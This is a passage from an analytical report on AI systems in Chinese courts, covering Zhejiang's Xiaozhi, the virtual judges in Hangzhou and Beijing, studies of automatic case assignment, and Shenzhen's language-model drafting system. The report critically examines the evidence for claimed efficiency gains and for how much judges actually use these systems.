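Of Xiaozhi's reported functions, asking procedural questions is the best supported by other sources. Gao Min quotes its opening lines at the ten-case hearing, where it announces an identity check and asks each side to state its details and its representatives' authority. Zhabina adds that the software transcribes testimony, analyses case materials and checks information against databases. The main evidence for outcome prediction and drafting in real cases is the developers' own statement.

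They also report large time savings. Hearings fell from two or three hours to 20 or 30 minutes, and judges announced their decision in court in 90 percent of cases instead of 40 percent. The average bank-loan case took 98 days in 2017 and 66 in 2020, but Xiaozhi was introduced only in September 2019, so other changes may account for some of that fall. Gao Min reports that financial cases with Xiaozhi took 39.4 percent less time on average than those handled in the traditional way. Banks' simplest cases may be the most likely to go to Xiaozhi, which would exaggerate its effect.

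Wei and colleagues had not applied FITS to criminal cases and urged great caution about doing so. They wrote that its predictions could be wrong and that nobody could fully trace how its networks reached them. Zhejiang's courts nevertheless extended the "smart trial" programme to criminal work. Gao Min reports that by May 2022 the Wenzhou Intermediate People's Court had a system for dangerous-driving cases, and the court in Keqiao had one that compared images in copyright disputes. It is unclear whether either system uses the methods in FITS.

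### The virtual judges in Hangzhou and Beijing

The Hangzhou Internet Court opened in 2017 to hear disputes that arise online, such as those over internet shopping and copyright. In December 2019 it showed reporters a virtual judge. Courthouse News' *Chinese Digital Courts*, a report from the news agency AFP, describes a black-robed figure on a screen, beneath China's national emblem, that prompted litigants to present their cases by video. In a pre-trial meeting, the figure asked whether the defendant objected to the nature of the plaintiff's blockchain evidence, and the answer was "No objection".

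Blockchain evidence is a digital file whose fingerprint is stored on several computers, so a court can check that nobody has altered the file since its owner registered it. The virtual judge's question would fit any case with such evidence, and a program like Xiaozhi's finite state machine could ask it without understanding the dispute. But *China's E-Justice Revolution* (2021), an article in Judicature, explains that judges generally accept electronic evidence as authentic if the other side does not object. A litigant who treated the question as a formality could therefore give up a useful defence.

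Court officials told AFP reporters that the virtual judge performed simple functions while human judges monitored the proceedings and made the major rulings. *Smart courts vehicles for genuine judicial reform* describes the same division of work, with the human judge making the final decision. The reporters saw a demonstration, but did not see the virtual judge weigh evidence, choose between two accounts of the facts, draft a judgment or decide a case. AFP does not report how many real cases had used it.

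The Hangzhou court also began a trial of an automated telephone assistant in April 2019. According to *Hangzhou Internet Court unveils AI voice assistant* (2019), it notifies people about their cases and confirms information with them. The software turns a caller's speech into text, looks for key information and matches it to a map of possible conversations. The court said the assistant recognised 85 percent of callers' intentions. A judge can listen in and take over, and callers who need a person can go through to the court's hotline. By August the assistant had completed 2,506 "call training sessions", which may have been practice calls.

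The Beijing Internet Court launched a virtual judge with a different role on 27 June 2019, about five months before the demonstration in Hangzhou. It was part of an online service centre. According to Xinhua's *Beijing Internet court launches AI judge* (2019), it received litigants and showed them how to use the court's online platform, which left human judges more time for trials. Reportedly, the designers copied the face, voice and gestures of one of the court's own judges, and the court used the figure only for "repetitive basic work".

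Litigants asked Beijing's virtual judge for help with their cases, while Hangzhou's virtual judge questioned them. Neither court reported that its virtual judge had decided a case. The label "AI judge" suggests otherwise, and AFP's report opens with "Artificial-intelligence judges" before explaining how little the Hangzhou one did. *China's E-Justice Revolution* calls reports that AI was replacing Chinese judges overstated and "quite misleading".

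## How much judges use the systems, and with what results

Figures about these systems can measure whether courts have installed them, whether judges use them, whether judges adopt their output, or whether cases then end differently or sooner. A court can install software that few of its judges open, judges who open it may ignore the result, and those who accept the result might have written the same thing without it. Most official figures measure installation or use, though news reports have sometimes treated them as evidence of influence.

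### The 2022 claims

In July 2022, Stephen Chen wrote in the South China Morning Post article *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that AI had a role in every verdict in China and had cut judges' average workload by more than a third. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited the Post and described a Supreme People's Court rule requiring judges to follow the AI's advice or explain in the case file why they did not.

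Chen's source was an article by Xu Jianfeng, director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, and five colleagues. Most of it is about the engineering problem of connecting thousands of systems that courts had built separately, and its claims are weaker than the news reports suggest. Xu and colleagues write that the network reaches the desk of every judge in the country, and they list functions the software offers there, including suggested laws, similar cases and draft documents. This is evidence that the software was installed, but they do not report how many judges used these functions, or in how many verdicts.

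They reported that judges' routine desk work fell by over 30 percent and that hearings became over 20 percent more efficient, but did not explain how they measured either. Routine desk work is only part of a judge's job. If it took up half of a judge's week, a 30 percent cut would reduce the whole workload by 15 percent, less than half of what Chen reported. It is also unclear whether the figure accounts for the work that software creates. Papagianneas notes that writers on smart courts generally do not question the efficiency gains, although court staff must select, clean and label data after a case ends to make it useful.

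There is also an error in the figures for time saved by the public. The article estimates a saving of about 200,000 person-years between 2019 and 2021. Chen gives 1.7 billion working hours, or about 8,500 hours per person-year. A whole year has only 8,760 hours, so the conversion seems to count nights and weekends as working time.

The article contains nothing about compulsory consultation. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 Opinions, issued five months after Chen's report, let users decline AI assistance. The claim that judges must consult AI may come from two real practices. Judges must search for similar cases in some situations, and Luo found platforms that required judges to justify departing from the usual outcome. Neither practice is a national duty to consult AI in every case or to obey it.

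### Incomplete records and untested algorithms

Outsiders have had little chance to check what the courts report. In 2021, Stern and colleagues ranked Chinese courts as world leaders in the automated analysis of judgments, despite doubts about incomplete data and untested algorithms. But they warned that this analysis could weaken judges' authority, increase inequality among court users and leave the state with new blind spots about its officials and citizens.

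In an interview with Wang, in *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts*, Benjamin Liebman, one of the co-authors, explained why the data are incomplete. Some of the reasons are harmless. Courts are not supposed to publish mediated cases or family disputes, and some local courts were slow to digitise their files. But there was also good evidence that sensitive cases, such as those involving powerful companies, tended not to appear online. Software trained only on the published judgments would learn little about how courts treat such companies.

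Courts published 19.2 million judgments in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023, as Yicai (第一财经) reported in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The number rose to about 11 million in 2025. A separate national database of judgments opened in January 2024, but only court staff can search it.

Liebman also said that nobody in China was yet asking how to check whether an algorithm was correct. In the United States, academics, journalists and civil society groups do some of this checking. He expected AI to be most useful in routine cases, which need it least because judges already handled many of them in a standard way.

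### When software assigns the cases

The largest study of outcomes concerns automatic case assignment, a tool that judges do not have to open. A division head or another member of staff used to choose the judge for each case, which left room for favouritism. The SPC began to move courts towards automatic assignment in 2014, and each province chose its own system and date. *Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo, 2025) uses the different dates to estimate the effects of the change.

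Zuo used procurement contracts to date the switch in 26 provinces, and checked the dates against more than 2,000 news items and policy documents. Eight provinces adopted random assignment, which ignores the characteristics of both the judge and the case. The other 18 adopted machine-learning systems, which pick a judge using patterns in earlier cases. Zuo then used 66 million published case documents to build two measures for each court division. The performance index combines the number of cases processed with the rates of appeal and reversal. The effort index uses the length of judgments and the number of legal provisions in them.

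The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose appeals rise from 10 to 13 per hundred cases in provinces that have switched, and from 10 to 12 over the same months in provinces that will switch later. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, or one appeal per hundred. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the switch, and Zuo found no sign that their trends differed beforehand. Zuo compared provinces that chose random assignment only with one another, and did the same for those that chose machine learning, because the two kinds of province differed from the start.

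Random assignment slightly reduced performance, by 0.054 standard deviations, and effort, by 0.114. There were about six more appeals per division each quarter, and judgments became about 47 characters shorter. Before the switch, experienced judges had been a little more likely to receive complicated cases, and random assignment ended this pattern.

With machine learning, the performance index rose by 0.025 and the effort index fell by 0.010, but neither change was statistically significant. Zuo suggests that the software reproduced the habits of the people who used to assign the cases. If so, it may also have reproduced some of their favouritism, which neither index measures.

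Zuo labels the draft preliminary and incomplete. It covers only published cases, although the results held in courts that disclosed at least 85 or 90 percent of their cases. Zuo treats the start of a province's contract as the date when all its courts switched, so a court that received the software late would be counted as using it before it actually did. Appeals are also an ambiguous measure, since people may appeal more often because they have come to trust the higher court. The study's findings do not apply to software that finds cases or drafts judgments, where a judge can review and reject the output.

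### Shenzhen: the judge decides, then the model writes

The best documented drafting system is in Shenzhen, a city of 18 million people next to Hong Kong. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began the project with a Chinese AI company in 2023 and assigned 11 judges to work on it full time. The court launched the system across the city for civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024, and later added administrative and criminal cases.

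The system is built on a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Yicai reports that the developers started from a leading Chinese model and trained it further on laws, judgments, legal scholarship and answers to judges' questions. The University of Oxford instead says the system was built on the SPC's own AI model. The system summarises the facts and the points in dispute, suggests questions for the hearing and drafts the reasoning of the judgment. It also looks up current law in a database while it writes, to reduce the risk of invented citations. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project from its early stages, considers that risk very low and says many judges agree, but he gives no measured error rate.

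Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a process in which the judge first reaches a decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. They expect this order to last however good the models become, because the law holds the judge responsible for the result.

In Zhejiang, Xiaozhi predicts the result before it drafts, and Luo described judges elsewhere who started from the software's recommendation. In Shenzhen, by contrast, Liu and Li see a risk in the judge's own first impression. If a judge wrongly dismisses a borrower's proof of repayment, having to write out the reasons might expose the mistake. But the model can supply a fluent justification within minutes, which may make the judge more confident in the error. Liu calls this an "echo of bias". He and Li tested the idea in an experiment with real judges and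 found mixed evidence, so the effect is plausible but not established.

Between July and November 2024, Liu visited about twenty judges and developers. That was better access than most researchers have had, but a small group for a whole city's courts. He is also close to the people he studies. Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026) identifies him as deputy director of a Ministry of Justice laboratory for legal data and equipment. In May 2026 he and Meng Tianyi drafted *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Guidelines on the Application of Agent Technology in the Judicial Field) for a joint group that included the Shenzhen court. Even so, he has raised awkward points, such as the guidelines' warning that AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of steps, could hollow out the core powers of judges.

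He said that many judges resisted the system at first because they had to learn a new way of working, but that most changed their minds after trying it. A senior judge who handles complicated company cases said that he could overlook a detail even after writing down all the facts, whereas the AI did not forget.

Judges who handle small loans remained uninterested in a tool that writes legal reasoning, since their cases seldom need elaborate reasoning and they can reuse a few paragraphs. Zhejiang developed Xiaozhi for loan disputes, but much of its advantage came from running standard hearings quickly. Some Shenzhen judges also found the system weak on the most complex cases, while others who specialise in company law used it for many of them.

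### Use by task

Shenzhen's white paper on judicial AI, released on 23 September 2026, gives totals for each type of task. Southern Metropolis Daily reports the figures up to 31 August:

| Task | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing case files | 609,000 | Cases |
| Assisting hearings | 269,000 | Occasions |
| Drafting | 678,000 | Documents |

The figures are hard to compare directly because they use different units. One case can produce several documents, so the 678,000 drafts do not necessarily mean that judges used AI for drafting in more cases than for review. Still, judges clearly use it less often for help with hearings than for help with reading files. Some cases end without a hearing, and the court expected the suggested questions to help mainly less experienced judges.

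According to the white paper, judges used the system in depth in over 700,000 cases. Shenzhen's courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025. At that rate they would have closed about 1.7 million in the 26 months after the launch, so judges used the system in depth in roughly two-fifths of them. The real share may be higher, because judges closed fewer cases in 2024. It also depends on what the white paper counts as in-depth use.

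This is much stronger evidence of use than that in the 2022 article. It does not show how much of the drafts judges adopt, because a draft is counted even if the judge deletes it and starts again. The share of the model's text that remains in final judgments would be a better measure. The court should be able to calculate it, since the system records its own analysis and the judge's actions.

### 744 cases per judge

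Judges in Shenzhen closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, a rise of about 50%. The headline on Zheng's article described this as handling cases "50% faster", but judges can close more cases in a year without spending less time on each.

The white paper credits AI alongside changes in how the courts manage trials, more specialised handling of cases and efforts to motivate staff. Any of these could raise the average. If a court sent all its simple debt claims to one team that could settle several in a morning, its judges would close more cases even if none of them used the software.

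Zheng reports that Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 261 more cases each than judges across Guangdong, the surrounding province, which implies a provincial average of 483. But this comparison covers only one year. Estimating the system's effect as Zuo did would also require knowing how much the average rose in comparable courts without the system while Shenzhen's rose by 249.

The white paper also reports that the appeal rate fell by 48 percent, and the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent them back fell by 65 percent. Rushed judgments might have led to more appeals, so these figures suggest that the extra speed did not obviously reduce quality. But the other reforms or a larger share of simple cases could also explain the declines.

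Savings on a single task are easier to link to software, but courts often leave out how they measured them. The University of Oxford credits an AI system at the Hainan High People's Court, in China's southern island province, with producing judgments in over 50 percent less time. It adds that "written judgments" take 70 percent less time and procedural documents up to 90 percent less. The university's profile does not explain how the first two figures differ, who timed the work or whether the totals include checking the drafts. The same doubts apply to China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025), which reports that Shenzhen's system cut the time to prepare documents from an hour to under five minutes.

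### The move to One Network

The SPC is extending Shenzhen's functions to other provinces through One Network (一张网), its national platform for handling cases and office work. *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a post by the Guizhou broadcaster 百姓关注, reports that 23 intermediate and basic courts in 11 provinces were testing the functions by September 2026. The post calls the results very good but gives no figures. The SPC plans to add more courts before introducing the functions nationwide.

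Shenzhen may be an unusually favourable place to start. Liu told Yicai that some courts in central and western cities have lighter caseloads and less need for AI. Some still rely heavily on paper files, which the software cannot read until staff have scanned them. He questioned whether the computing power would be worth its cost in such courts. A court vice-president worried that judges who are good with AI would pull further ahead of their colleagues.

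The Supreme People's Court is drafting Opinions on Regulating AI-Assisted Adjudication. In November 2026 it described two meetings at which legislators, scholars, lawyers and officials gave their views on the draft. They agreed that judges must lead, that the quality of judgments must come before efficiency, and that courts must not rush ahead for publicity or to be first. They also wanted to strengthen court leaders' responsibility for supervising trials, so the new rules may not loosen the control that Papagianneas and Luo found in earlier systems.

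One participant proposed ethical tests before courts start using a system, monitoring throughout its use and an objective assessment afterwards, which would produce the evidence that is now missing. Others asked the SPC to put the prohibited uses in a separate chapter and to consult more front-line judges.

One Network could eventually replace much of what the provinces built. Xu Jianfeng (2023), in *Exemplifying Objective Information Theory*, counted more than 13,000 information systems connected with the smart courts, from data networks to trial assistants. The 2022 article by the information centre of the Supreme People's Court (SPC) attributes this fragmentation to budget rules that required the SPC and local courts to spend their technology funds separately, so each local system served its own court first. Xu Jianfeng and colleagues already expected courts to move from building their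 own systems to sharing services.

Provincial courts are still building their own systems. The tender from the Shanghai High People's Court is one example, and the city's 206 System had reached its fourth version by September 2025. Much less is known about Rui Faguan and Xiaozhi. They do not appear in the SPC's account of the November meetings or in the reports on the 23-court trial, and it is unclear whether courts in Beijing and Zhejiang still use them, have moved their functions to One Network or have dropped them.
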